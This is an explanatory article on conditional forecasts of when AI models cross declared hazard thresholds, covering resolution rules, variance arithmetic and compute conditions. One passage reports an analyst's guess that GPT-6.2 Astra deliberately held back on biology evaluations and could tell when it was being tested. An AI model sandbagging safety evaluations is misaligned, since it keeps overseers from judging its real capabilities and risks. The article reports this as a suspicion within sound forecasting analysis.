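# Conditional forecasts of dangerous AI capability thresholds: compute, investment and policy as stated conditions

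## What a conditional forecast of an AI hazard threshold is

A conditional forecast of an AI hazard threshold is an estimate of when, or how probably, AI systems will reach a defined level of dangerous capability if a stated condition holds. The condition might be the amount of computing power a developer uses for a single model, a level of spending on data centres, or a licensing law. "There is a 30% chance that by 2029 an AI model will be able to walk a novice through making a biological weapon" is an ordinary forecast. Adding "if no developer trains a model more than ten times the size of today's largest" makes it conditional.

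Such forecasts belong to a larger effort to predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most economically valuable work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed that effort for the American research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that forecasters rely on surveys of experts, prediction markets, models that extrapolate from computing power, and scenario analysis, and that the answers depend heavily on what the forecaster has to predict. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Hazard thresholds are a narrower target, and some developers have written them down.

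### Thresholds and who has declared them

A hazard threshold is a defined level of AI capability at which serious harm becomes materially easier and the developer is meant to add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases such a model. A model at the Critical level opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model.

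In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks at scale, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It counts as Critical if it can, without human help, find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets given only a high-level goal.

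In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it runs the whole engineering cycle itself once connected to laboratory equipment. Anthropic has two similar thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that it had not crossed CB-2.

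By late 2026 OpenAI had announced models at four of its six levels.

| OpenAI category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | July 2025, ChatGPT agent | Not declared as of November 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | February 2026 | September 2026, GPT-6 Astra |
| AI self-improvement | November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra | Not declared as of November 2026 |

The wording of these announcements varies, which matters to anyone who has to settle a forecast by them. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology while conceding in its safety report that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Within a month, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a firm finding that the model met the threshold. Even that finding took some judgment, because the definition refers to "many"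 hardened systems and the expert-led tests that OpenAI described concerned a browser and an operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and chained them into working attacks.

The most recent addition is in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the company's determination that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it is deploying externally at High for self-improvement. The word "externally" leaves open the possibility that an unreleased model reached High earlier.

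A company may declare that a model has reached a capability threshold before or after the model actually does. It may apply the label early as a precaution, or late if its tests understate what the model can do. thezvi suspects something like the second case in biology. OpenAI's high-level biology tests showed a slight regression from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, yet Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, and OpenAI reported more signs that the newer model could tell when it was being evaluated. thezvi's best guess is that the model held back, though other explanations would fit. Forecasters who predict the date of a declaration therefore have to predict the company's behaviour as well as the model's ability.

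### The parts of a conditional question

A usable conditional question has four parts. The condition is the input or event the forecaster takes as given. The outcome is the event or date to forecast, assuming the condition holds. The deadline is when the question closes. The resolution rule sets out who decides what happened, what evidence they use, and how they handle unclear cases.

It is often unclear whether a forecast came true. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. But Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that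 a setup error had started the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login credentials. Most people would say the prediction was wrong, and AISI's chief executive admitted that he had expected the test to last much longer. One could reply that no model has yet passed the test as designed. The purpose of a resolution rule is to settle such disputes in advance, before anyone has a stake in the answer.

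Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. For example, a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, using methods that get ten times as much out of each operation as those of a chosen base year, has an effective compute of 10^28. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

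Here is a specimen question on a compute condition.

> Suppose that on 31 March 2028 the research group Epoch AI lists at least one model that finished training by 31 December 2027 with estimated training compute of at least 10^28 FLOP. What is the probability that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, OpenAI states in a system card or official post that one of its models meets the Critical threshold for biological and chemical capability, as worded in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework (15 April 2025)? Statements that OpenAI "cannot rule out" the threshold, or is treating a model as Critical out of caution, do not count. If OpenAI has replaced version 2, three reviewers named in advance will decide by majority vote whether its published evidence meets the old wording. If Epoch AI lists no such model, the question is not scored.

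The clause about version 2 keeps the question's meaning fixed. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework, so a question that referred only to "OpenAI's Critical threshold" could change its meaning while it was still open. The final sentence covers the case where the condition does not occur. Forecasters then call the question annulled and never score it.

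A forecast conditioned on larger training runs becomes somewhat less informative if capability comes increasingly from other sources. In 2025, OpenAI gave as one reason for updating its framework that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities without as much training as before. A question writer who suspects this shift may prefer to state the condition in effective compute, which also counts algorithmic gains. Outsiders find that figure harder to check because the algorithmic gain is itself an estimate.

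OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, offers a starting point for a regulatory condition. It argued for shared standards under which developers could pass successive capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The company favoured perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as the main basis for setting the thresholds. If the proposal became law, a forecaster might ask this question.

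> Suppose that a United States federal statute in force on 30 June 2028 forbids developers to release a model above a stated capability threshold until a federal body has accepted evidence that its safeguards are sufficient. What is the probability that, by 31 December 2029, a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind meets the Critical definition of AI self-improvement in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework? Voluntary commitments, state laws and statutes suspended by a court do not satisfy the condition. Three reviewers named in advance will decide the outcome by majority vote from published evidence, regardless of what the developer has announced. If no such statute is in force on 30 June 2028, the question will not be scored.

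The resolution rule deliberately differs from the earlier one. Under such a law, declaring a crossing could cost a developer months of sales, so developers would have a reason to word their findings carefully. A question that relied on their announcements might then record fewer crossings only because companies disclosed less. Relying on reviewers reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, since reviewers also depend on what companies publish.

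OpenAI defines Critical self-improvement as either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generational improvement in models achieved in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks) and sustained for several months. OpenAI labels the agent a leading indicator and the speed-up a lagging one, so it expects them at different dates. Either one satisfies the specimen forecast, which in practice is therefore about whichever comes first.

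### The arithmetic

Write C for the condition and T for the outcome, here that a developer crosses the threshold by the deadline. The conditional probability of T given C is the share of the probability of C in which T also happens:

$$P(T \mid C) = \frac{P(T \text{ and } C)}{P(C)}$$

Imagine 100 equally likely futures. In 60 of them some developer completes a very large training run by the end of 2027, and in 30 of those 60 a developer crosses the threshold by the end of 2028. The conditional probability is 30/60, or 50%. In the 40 futures without the large run, a developer crosses in 8, which gives 20%. Overall there are 38 crossings in 100 futures. The law of total probability says the same thing in general form, that an overall probability is the average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each condition is:

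$$P(T) = P(T \mid C)\,P(C) + P(T \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)$$

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.38$$

Forecasters call the weights, 0.6 and 0.4, scenario weights. A second forecaster might agree about the technology, with the same 50% and 20%, but put the chance of the large run at 90%. Her overall figure would be 47%, and the two forecasters would appear to disagree about AI when they disagree only about investment. Forecasters can also reach the same overall figure while disagreeing about the technology. A third forecaster might put the large run at 60%, like the first, but think the chance of crossing is 60% with it and only 5% without it. His total would be 0.36 + 0.02, again 38%, but nearly all of the risk in his forecast comes from the large run, while the first forecaster still sees a 20% chance of crossing without it.

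The order of the terms also matters. In the original example, 30 of the 38 futures with a crossing contain the large run, so the probability of the run given a crossing is about 79%. The probability of a crossing given the run is 50%, and the two are easy to confuse.

### Three things it can be confused with

An unconditional forecast, like the 38% above, gives a probability or date for the outcome that already includes all the uncertainty about inputs. Many public statements are unconditional forecasts even when they depend on an assumption. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cyber (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). Its scores on one type of hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, and it expected the trajectory to continue. The forecast held up well, since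 the first model that OpenAI treated as High followed in February. But it depended on an unstated condition, so readers could not tell from it what OpenAI would have expected if training budgets had been cut in half.

A scenario narrative describes one course of events in detail and need not attach a probability to it. Defence agencies prepare for a crisis over Taiwan this way, without first agreeing on how likely one is, and Sarma and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. This may well be enough for deciding what to prepare for, but it helps less in deciding how to divide spending between preparations. Each added detail also makes the whole story less probable but often more convincing, so readers can overestimate its likelihood. A conditional forecast fixes only the one or two details that matter for the decision and leaves the rest open.

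The confusion that matters most in practice is between a conditional forecast and a claim about what a policy would cause. P(T | C) is the probability of the outcome in futures where the condition holds, whether or not the condition causes it. After its August 2026 warning, for example, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. An outsider who learned of the delay would have been right to raise their probability that OpenAI would soon declare a Critical model, and within weeks it did. The company slowed down because the model already looked dangerous, so the delay was evidence of the capability and not a cause of it. New laws can also follow alarming results, so an answer to the regulatory specimen above is not yet an estimate of what the statute would achieve.

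### Why planners ask for them

Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers have tended to make little use of forecasts, partly because an official told only that an event has a 20% chance learns almost nothing about whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend building forecasts around conditional questions that ask how the expected dates would move under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. They argue from experience with policy planning, not from measured results. Language models did most of the drafting of their report, with researchers directing and checking it. Strictly, the official in their example wants to know whether the action would cause a change, and a conditional probability answers that only when the condition is not itself a result of the outcome.

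A single date for a hazard threshold combines assumptions about how much companies will spend, what governments will permit, and what capabilities a given amount of computing will produce. Different people need to act on different parts of that forecast. A finance ministry may know more than any AI researcher about whether data centres will get their funding. A legislator has some control over regulation but none over algorithms. The head of a biosecurity agency controls neither, and mainly needs to know how many years she has in the bad case. If they are given only "2029, most likely", none of them can replace the assumptions they know more about with their own. They can if the forecast gives a date for each spending path and legal regime. The forecaster is then responsible for the link from inputs to outcome, not for predicting next year's capital budgets.

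## Which part of the forecast error conditioning removes

A forecast of a dangerous capability threshold can be wrong because the inputs differed from what the forecaster expected, for example because companies built fewer data centres. This is input error. The forecast can also be wrong when the inputs were as expected, because the forecaster misjudged how much capability a given amount of computing produces. This is mapping error. Conditioning the forecast on its inputs removes input error but not mapping error.

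Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, make the same distinction for epidemic models, calling the two errors scenario deviation and model miscalibration. In their example, an airline projects earnings for a 2% and a 5% rise in travel and then sees a rise of 3%. If the airline compares either projection with its actual earnings, it can't tell how much of the gap comes from the travel figure and how much from a bad model. Howerton and Lessler argue that miscalibration matters more, because decision-makers act on the projections for the scenarios the modeller chose. But input error may account for most of the uncertainty or very little of it, and a forecaster can work out which from her own numbers.

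### The variance split

Let T be the number of years until a developer crosses the threshold, and let X be the input, say the growth rate of training compute. The variance of T is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the variance. Write μ for the overall mean of T, and m(X) for the mean of T once the forecaster knows X. The distance between any outcome and the overall mean then breaks into two parts:

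$$T - \mu = \big(T - m(X)\big) + \big(m(X) - \mu\big)$$

Squaring both sides gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(T − m(X))(m(X) − μ). At any fixed value of X, m(X) − μ is a constant, and T − m(X) averages zero because m(X) is the mean of T at that value. The cross term therefore averages zero. With E standing for "average of", and E[T | X] as the usual notation for m(X), what remains is

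$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = E[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid X)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[T \mid X])$$

Conditioning on the input X removes Var(E[T | X]), the variance between scenario means, which exists only because the forecaster doesn't know which scenario will happen. It leaves E[Var(T | X)], the average variance within a scenario, which is her remaining uncertainty about the date T once she knows the input.

### An invented example

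Suppose a forecaster gives fast compute growth a probability of 0.6 and slow growth 0.4. With fast growth she expects a crossing in 2 years, with an SD of 1 year. With slow growth she expects it in 5 years, with an SD of 1.5. Her overall mean is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2 years, and the two parts of the variance are

$$E[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid X)] = 0.6 \times 1^2 + 0.4 \times 1.5^2 = 1.5$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(E[T \mid X]) = 0.6 \times (2 - 3.2)^2 + 0.4 \times (5 - 3.2)^2 = 2.16$$

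The total is 3.66, of which conditioning removes 2.16, or 59%. If she were less sure of the link between compute and capability, her SDs might be 2 and 3 years. With the same scenario means, conditioning would still remove 2.16, but from a larger total.

| | SDs of 1 and 1.5 years | SDs of 2 and 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance within scenarios | 1.50 | 6.00 |
| Variance between scenario means | 2.16 | 2.16 |
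| Total variance | 3.66 | 8.16 |
| Share that conditioning removes | 59% | 26% |
| Typical spread before conditioning | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |
| Typical spread after conditioning | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |

The percentage cuts in variance slightly overstate how much conditioning narrows the forecast, because variance is in squared years. A 59% cut in variance is a 36% cut in the SD, and a 26% cut in variance reduces an SD of nearly three years by only about five months.

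The reduction is also an average over scenarios, and conditioning on a particular scenario can increase the variance. In the wider example, the variance under slow growth is 3², or 9, which is more than the total of 8.16. A forecaster who learned that growth would be slow would become less sure of the date, because slow growth puts the crossing further off and she knows less about distant years.

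The variance that conditioning removes also depends on the scenario weights. With two scenarios, the variance between their means is w(1 − w)d², where w is the weight of one scenario and d is the gap between the means. At w = 0.6 and d = 3, this gives the 2.16 above. For someone who is 90% sure of fast growth, it is only 0.81, or 42% of her total variance in the narrower example. Conditional forecasts therefore help most when people are unsure about the input and the input strongly affects the date.

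T has no finite mean if there is some chance that no developer ever crosses the threshold. Forecasters can instead predict whether a crossing happens before a deadline, counting a crossing as 1 and no crossing as 0. The variance then splits in the same way. The earlier example gave a 50% chance of a crossing with a very large training run, a 20% chance without one, and a 60% chance of the run. The total variance is 0.38 × 0.62, or about 0.236, and the variance between the scenarios is 0.24 × 0.3², or about 0.022, so conditioning removes about 9% of the variance. A 30-point difference in probability would matter a great deal to most policymakers, but most of the uncertainty about whether a crossing will happen remains even when they know whether the run takes place.

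A planner who doesn't know the input either still faces the whole variance of 3.66. The conditional forecast shows only that she could remove 2.16 of it by learning about compute, which may be hard. The textbook section *Forecasting with regression* warns that predicting a model's inputs can be harder than predicting the outcome without them.

### Why a smaller spread is not greater accuracy

The calculations so far use the forecaster's own means and SDs, and she may be wrong about both. Suppose her spreads and weights are right but each of her conditional means is 3 years too early, so the true means are 5 years under fast growth and 8 under slow. The average squared error of a forecast is its variance plus the square of its bias, which is 3.66 + 9 = 12.66 without conditioning and 1.5 + 9 = 10.5 with it. Conditioning reduces her typical error from about 3.6 years to 3.2, while the typical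 spread she gives in her conditional forecasts is 1.2 years.

A bias that all the scenarios share matters less when a planner only wants to compare them, because it drops out when one date is subtracted from the other. Slow growth still delays the crossing by 3 years, as the forecaster said. An official deciding whether a slowdown is worthwhile could use these forecasts, but they would not help an official who has to finish a biodefence programme before the threshold is crossed.

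Forecasters may state spreads that are too small. Clements (2014), in *Forecast Uncertainty*, compared the uncertainty reported by forecasters of US inflation and output growth with their actual errors. They tended to be overconfident at horizons of a year or more and underconfident at shorter ones. Most questions about hazard thresholds look at least a year ahead. AI forecasters may not behave like macroeconomists, but they have had fewer chances to learn from their mistakes.

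### Errors that cancel

An unconditional forecast can also be right because two mistakes offset each other. Suppose a forecaster expects training compute to double 4 times over some period, and each doubling of compute to give half a doubling of the time horizon. If the time horizon starts at 8 hours, she forecasts 4 × 0.5 = 2 doublings, to 32 hours. Compute actually doubles only twice, but each doubling gives a full doubling of the time horizon, which still reaches 32 hours.

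If she is given the true compute figure, her forecast becomes 2 × 0.5 = 1 doubling, or 16 hours, which is half the correct answer. Removing the input error makes the forecast worse because that error had been offsetting the mapping error.

Howerton and Lessler have a formula for this. It compares the forecast with what would have happened had the forecaster's input come true, and then compares that with what did happen:

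$$\underbrace{2 - 2}_{\text{observed error}} = \underbrace{(2 - 4)}_{\text{mapping error}} + \underbrace{(4 - 2)}_{\text{input error}}$$

In this example, 4 doublings of compute would have produced 4 doublings of the time horizon. The errors are −2 and +2, so the observed error is zero. Howerton and Lessler propose adding the absolute sizes instead, which gives a total error of 4. They write that such a model "gets the right answer, but for the wrong reason". In a real case, an evaluator has to estimate how many times the time horizon would have doubled, because compute didn't double 4 times.

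A forecast that is right for the wrong reason can mislead policymakers. An official who trusts the forecaster because of her success may ask her what a cap on training compute would achieve. Her mapping implies that preventing one doubling of compute would cut the time horizon by about 29%, when it would actually cut it by half. The official would then underestimate the cap's effect because of a mapping error that was not visible in the forecaster's record.

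Some published AI forecasts have this multiplicative form. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that time horizons grow in proportion to compute, and estimates the ratio from OpenAI's past models. It then applies that ratio to two futures, one in which OpenAI's compute keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate and one in which growth slows after about 2028. If the ratio is wrong, both curves are wrong in the same direction. Unlike with the 3-year bias above, comparing the curves doesn't cancel this error, because it also changes the estimated delay.

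### What a condition leaves in or adds

Conditioning doesn't remove error from inputs the condition doesn't name. *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, estimated when developers would have enough effective compute to train an AGI, and centred its forecast on the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year when the real figure was about 200%.

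If Cotra had published a forecast conditional on training compute, better algorithms would have been part of the mapping, and conditioning would not have removed any of her error about them. Conditioning on effective compute, which includes algorithmic progress, would have made that error an input error and removed it. The wording of the condition therefore determines which mistakes count as input error. Fixing effective compute would have improved Cotra's record, but a planner would then have had to forecast algorithmic progress herself, and she would probably have done no better.

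Howerton and Lessler raise the same difficulty with assumptions that every scenario shares, such as a single figure for how well a vaccine works. If the figure proves wrong, an evaluator can excuse the modeller by treating it as one more condition, or count the error against the model by treating it as part of the model. They advise modellers to settle this when they design the scenarios, so that nobody can choose the more favourable interpretation afterwards. Astral Codex Ten quotes a related criticism of Cotra's model by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who thought it overconfident because it used single values for core variables such as algorithmic efficiency. A single value acts as an unstated condition, so the forecast's total variance leaves out the uncertainty about that variable. Cotra told readers she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, but her model still gave less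 than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

Conditions far outside past experience are a separate problem. In a simple regression, where the forecaster fits a straight line to n past observations of an input x and an outcome y, the approximate 95% interval for a new outcome is

$$\hat{y} \pm 1.96\,\hat{\sigma}\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x - \bar{x})^2}{(n-1)s_x^2}}$$

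Here σ̂ is the typical size of the past misses, x̄ is the average past input, and s_x is the SD of past inputs. The last fraction grows with the square of the distance between the new input and the average one. With ten past observations, the interval is 38% wider for an input 3 SDs from the average than for an average input, and more than twice as wide for an input 6 SDs away. *Forecasting with regression* applies the formula to US data. When quarterly income grows by its historical average of 0.72%, the model forecasts consumption growth of 0.75%, with a 95% interval from −0.45% to 1.94%. The interval is much wider when income grows by 10%.

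Even the wider interval assumes that the relationship stays linear where nobody has data. The conditions that interest governments most, such as a moratorium on large training runs or a hundredfold increase in compute, often have no precedent. A forecaster who has only seen compute rise has little basis for predicting what happens when it stops rising, and should give that scenario a larger SD, even if that makes the conditional forecast look less useful.

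A vague condition leaves some input error in the forecast. Suppose "slow growth" in the invented example covers two equally likely cases, one with a mean of 4 years and one with a mean of 6. The gap between these cases accounts for 1 of the 2.25 variance under slow growth, and doubt about the mapping accounts for the other 1.25. If the question named the growth rate, conditioning would remove 70% of the total variance instead of 59%. The wording matters even more when several people forecast, since one may read "slow" as half the present rate and another as no growth.

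Finally, conditioning on compute does not remove noise in measuring whether a model has crossed the threshold. Epoch AI publishes an index of general AI capability with a 90% interval around each score. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7, with an interval from 140.9 to 143.7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, scored 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. If a question had set its threshold at 143, the best estimates would make Gemini 2.5 Pro the first model to cross it. But both intervals include 143, so o1 might have crossed it already, or Gemini might have fallen short, which would move the crossing to o3 in April. The crossing date is therefore uncertain by four months, even though the release dates are known.

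The same noise in scores creates more uncertainty about dates when progress is slow. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 2.8-point interval around o1's score equals two to three months of progress. It estimates 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, and at that rate the interval equals five to six months. Measurements of hazard thresholds are probably noisier than this index, as the conflicting biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest.

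### Scoring a forecast as issued and re-running it

Once the deadline passes, an evaluator can score the published forecast against the outcome. For an unconditional forecast, this score mixes input error with mapping error. Alternatively, she can put the true inputs into the forecaster's model and score the result. In the example of cancelling errors, the published forecast gets a perfect score, but the re-run forecast misses by one doubling.

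*Forecasting with regression* calls these ex-ante and ex-post forecasts. An ex-ante forecast uses only information available when the forecaster made it, while an ex-post forecast also uses the values the inputs later took. Comparing their errors helps to show whether a miss came from poor forecasts of the inputs or from a poor model. The ex-ante score is what matters to a planner who relied on the forecast, but the ex-post score is a better guide to whether she should rely on the same mapping again under different inputs.

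When an evaluator can't re-run a forecast, scoring only the published scenario that came closest to reality can give systematically biased estimates of the forecast's error. Howerton and Lessler showed this by simulating an outbreak in 50 places. Imperfect models projected the number of infections if 30% or 50% of people were vaccinated, while the actual coverage in each place fell somewhere in between. The simulation also showed what would have happened at exactly 30% and 50%, so they could measure each model's true error. Scoring the closest scenario made some bad projections look good, because the difference in coverage offset the model's mistake, and made some nearly perfect projections look bad.

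Howerton and Lessler then re-ran each model at the true coverage in each place, measured its error, and estimated from the pattern across places what the error would have been at 30% and 50% coverage. The estimated errors were statistically indistinguishable from the true ones in 14 of 20 comparisons. A second method, which used the outcomes in all 50 places to estimate what would have happened at 30% and 50%, met the same standard in 10 of 20. Howerton and Lessler still prefer the second method in most real cases because it doesn't require re-running the models.

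Either method is hard to apply to AI, because both need many places with different inputs and the first crossing of a hazard threshold happens only once worldwide. An evaluator could treat developers as the places, since they train with different amounts of compute. But there are few of them, and they learn from each other's results, so they are much less independent than the simulated places were. For most AI forecasts, then, a re-run will show the mapping error only at the input that occurred, which can differ from the error in the scenario a planner acted on. In the doublings example, the error is 1 doubling at the true compute and 2 at the compute the forecaster expected.

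Howerton and Lessler point out that modellers who re-run a model already knowing the outcome may have an incentive to let it influence the new run. They propose specifying in advance a simpler model that gives a projection for any value of the input. A forecaster who works by judgment can similarly agree in advance how to interpolate between her scenarios. If she forecasts 2 years under fast growth and 5 under slow growth, and agrees to interpolate linearly, then her forecast for growth halfway between the two is 3.5 years. Without such a rule, she could choose an interpolation afterwards that matches the outcome.

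*Forecasting with regression* allows an ex-post forecast to use the later values of the inputs, but not to re-estimate the model from the outcomes it is meant to predict. In the doublings example, an evaluator who updated the return on compute as well as the amount would replace 0.5 with 1.0 and get 2 × 1.0 = 2. The new forecast would match the outcome exactly, but only because she had used the outcome to produce it.

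## Compute and investment as conditions

Conditioning a forecast on compute or spending helps only if those inputs are hard to predict and a given amount of compute yields about the same capability at the deadline as it did when the forecast was made. Past forecasts of AI spending contain large errors, so conditioning on spending can remove some uncertainty. But developers get more capability out of each operation every year, so a compute condition constrains the forecast less the further away the deadline is.

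### How well people have predicted the inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on short-range questions. The Institute asked how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The median answer was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts (Hadshar, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*).

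The true figure was probably several times higher. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that pre-training GPT-4.5, the first stage, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, cost around $200 million. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so most of the pre-training probably took place in 2024. On this estimate, the superforecasters were too low by a factor of nearly six and the experts by more than three. The error may be larger, since Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than Grok 4, at roughly $500 million.

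The participants also expected slow growth after 2024. From their answers for 2024 to 2050, Hadshar infers that spending would grow by 6% to 11% a year for superforecasters and 6% to 20% for experts. Epoch AI's extrapolation of past trends gave 34% to 91%. At the experts' highest rate, $60 million in 2024 would grow to about $175 million in 2030, still less than the lower estimate for GPT-4.5.

Some participants argued that the largest runs had cost about $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting back, and that cheaper chips would offset larger models. They were right that the steep trend of the 2010s could not continue, since one team calculated that it would bring the cost to $200 billion by 2023 or 2024. But they thought costs had levelled off, when costs were still rising at a slower rate.

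They also underestimated what AI would be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and domain experts 24.6%. Low spending forecasts may explain part of this. But without knowing what the participants would have predicted for a $200 million training run, nobody can separate their error about spending from their error about what a given level of spending would produce.

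Hadshar's comparison gives some idea of how much forecasters disagree about inputs such as spending, and how much they disagree about what a given amount of compute can produce. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model estimates when transformative AI will arrive (roughly, AI with an economic effect on the scale of the industrial revolution). The median date was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' inputs and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Growth in spending accounted for more of the gap than any other input. The superforecasters also did not accept the model's mapping from compute to capability. With their inputs the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly, with transformative AI defined as a year in which world output rises 15% above its previous peak, they gave 3.75%. If everyone had agreed on spending and algorithms, the dates would have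 been much closer together, but a large disagreement about what compute can produce would have remained.

Cotra's 2020 forecasts of spending and computing prices came close, though Astral Codex Ten says that she ignored changes in how long training runs last. Results on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are harder to interpret for the question *What will be the maximum compute*, which asks about the largest training run. It covers several dates, one of which resolved at 321,000 petaFLOPS-days, or about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The forecast displayed with that result had a median of 17,000 and an upper quartile of 37,000, so the outcome would be 19 times the median. But the forecast may belong to another date, which resolved at 31,700, within the middle half of the forecast.

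Sarma and colleagues count compute trends and capital investment among the forecasting inputs with "genuine predictive signal", because compute trends depend on hardware economics and investors commit their own money. This seems more plausible for industry totals than for any one company or model.

### What a compute condition has to specify

OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more compute for each numbered generation of GPT than for the previous one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to follow that trend. But Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

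According to Epoch AI, OpenAI found a cheaper way to improve performance. From about September 2024, developers learned to get much more out of post-training, the later stage in which a model practises on problems and receives feedback. In Epoch AI's illustration, $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training give the same performance as $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of newer post-training. OpenAI was under pressure from rivals, and applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments than it could spare.

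Suppose a forecaster in 2024 had given a probability for some capability on the condition that GPT-5 would use at least 10^27 FLOP. Her question would have been annulled because the condition was not met. If her condition had been "no more compute than GPT-4.5", the question would have counted, but she would probably have underestimated capability.

OpenAI's total compute for research and development was rising at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on it in 2024 and, based on projections reported in the press, about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. A condition therefore has to specify whether it means compute for a final training run, for experiments, or for inference (running a finished model for users).

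The effect of a compute limit depends on which compute it covers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats experiment compute as the source of algorithmic progress. With the figures it cites for OpenAI, growth in experiment compute adds about as much to the time horizon as growth in training runs. Under these assumptions, a law that froze the size of training runs but let experiment compute keep growing would remove only about half of the growth in time horizons, whereas a freeze on all research compute would eventually remove nearly all of it.

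The condition also has to specify whose compute counts. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Over the same period, the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, or about 56-fold in total. A condition such as "some developer trains a model with 10^27 FLOP" could therefore be met by a mediocre model. Epoch AI cites Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as a large model that did not clearly beat its smaller rivals.

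Even for a single model, it is not obvious which compute to count. Developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of its training compute. Counting the larger model's training makes the compute figure more than 30 times higher, so the question's writer should decide in advance whether to include it.

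Dollars suit a finance ministry better than FLOP, but dollar figures are hard to convert into compute and depend on accounting choices. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* relies on guesses about which chips OpenAI used, how busy they were and what they cost to convert the company's spending into FLOP. Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion for 2024 assumes that OpenAI spreads the cost of its research chips over two years. Spreading it over four years would raise that figure to $7 billion and reduce the later rise to $9 billion from 80% to 29%.

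The AI capability a dollar buys also changes over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year, because of competition, better hardware and better algorithms. A condition stated in FLOP avoids the effects of competition and better hardware, but not those of better algorithms.

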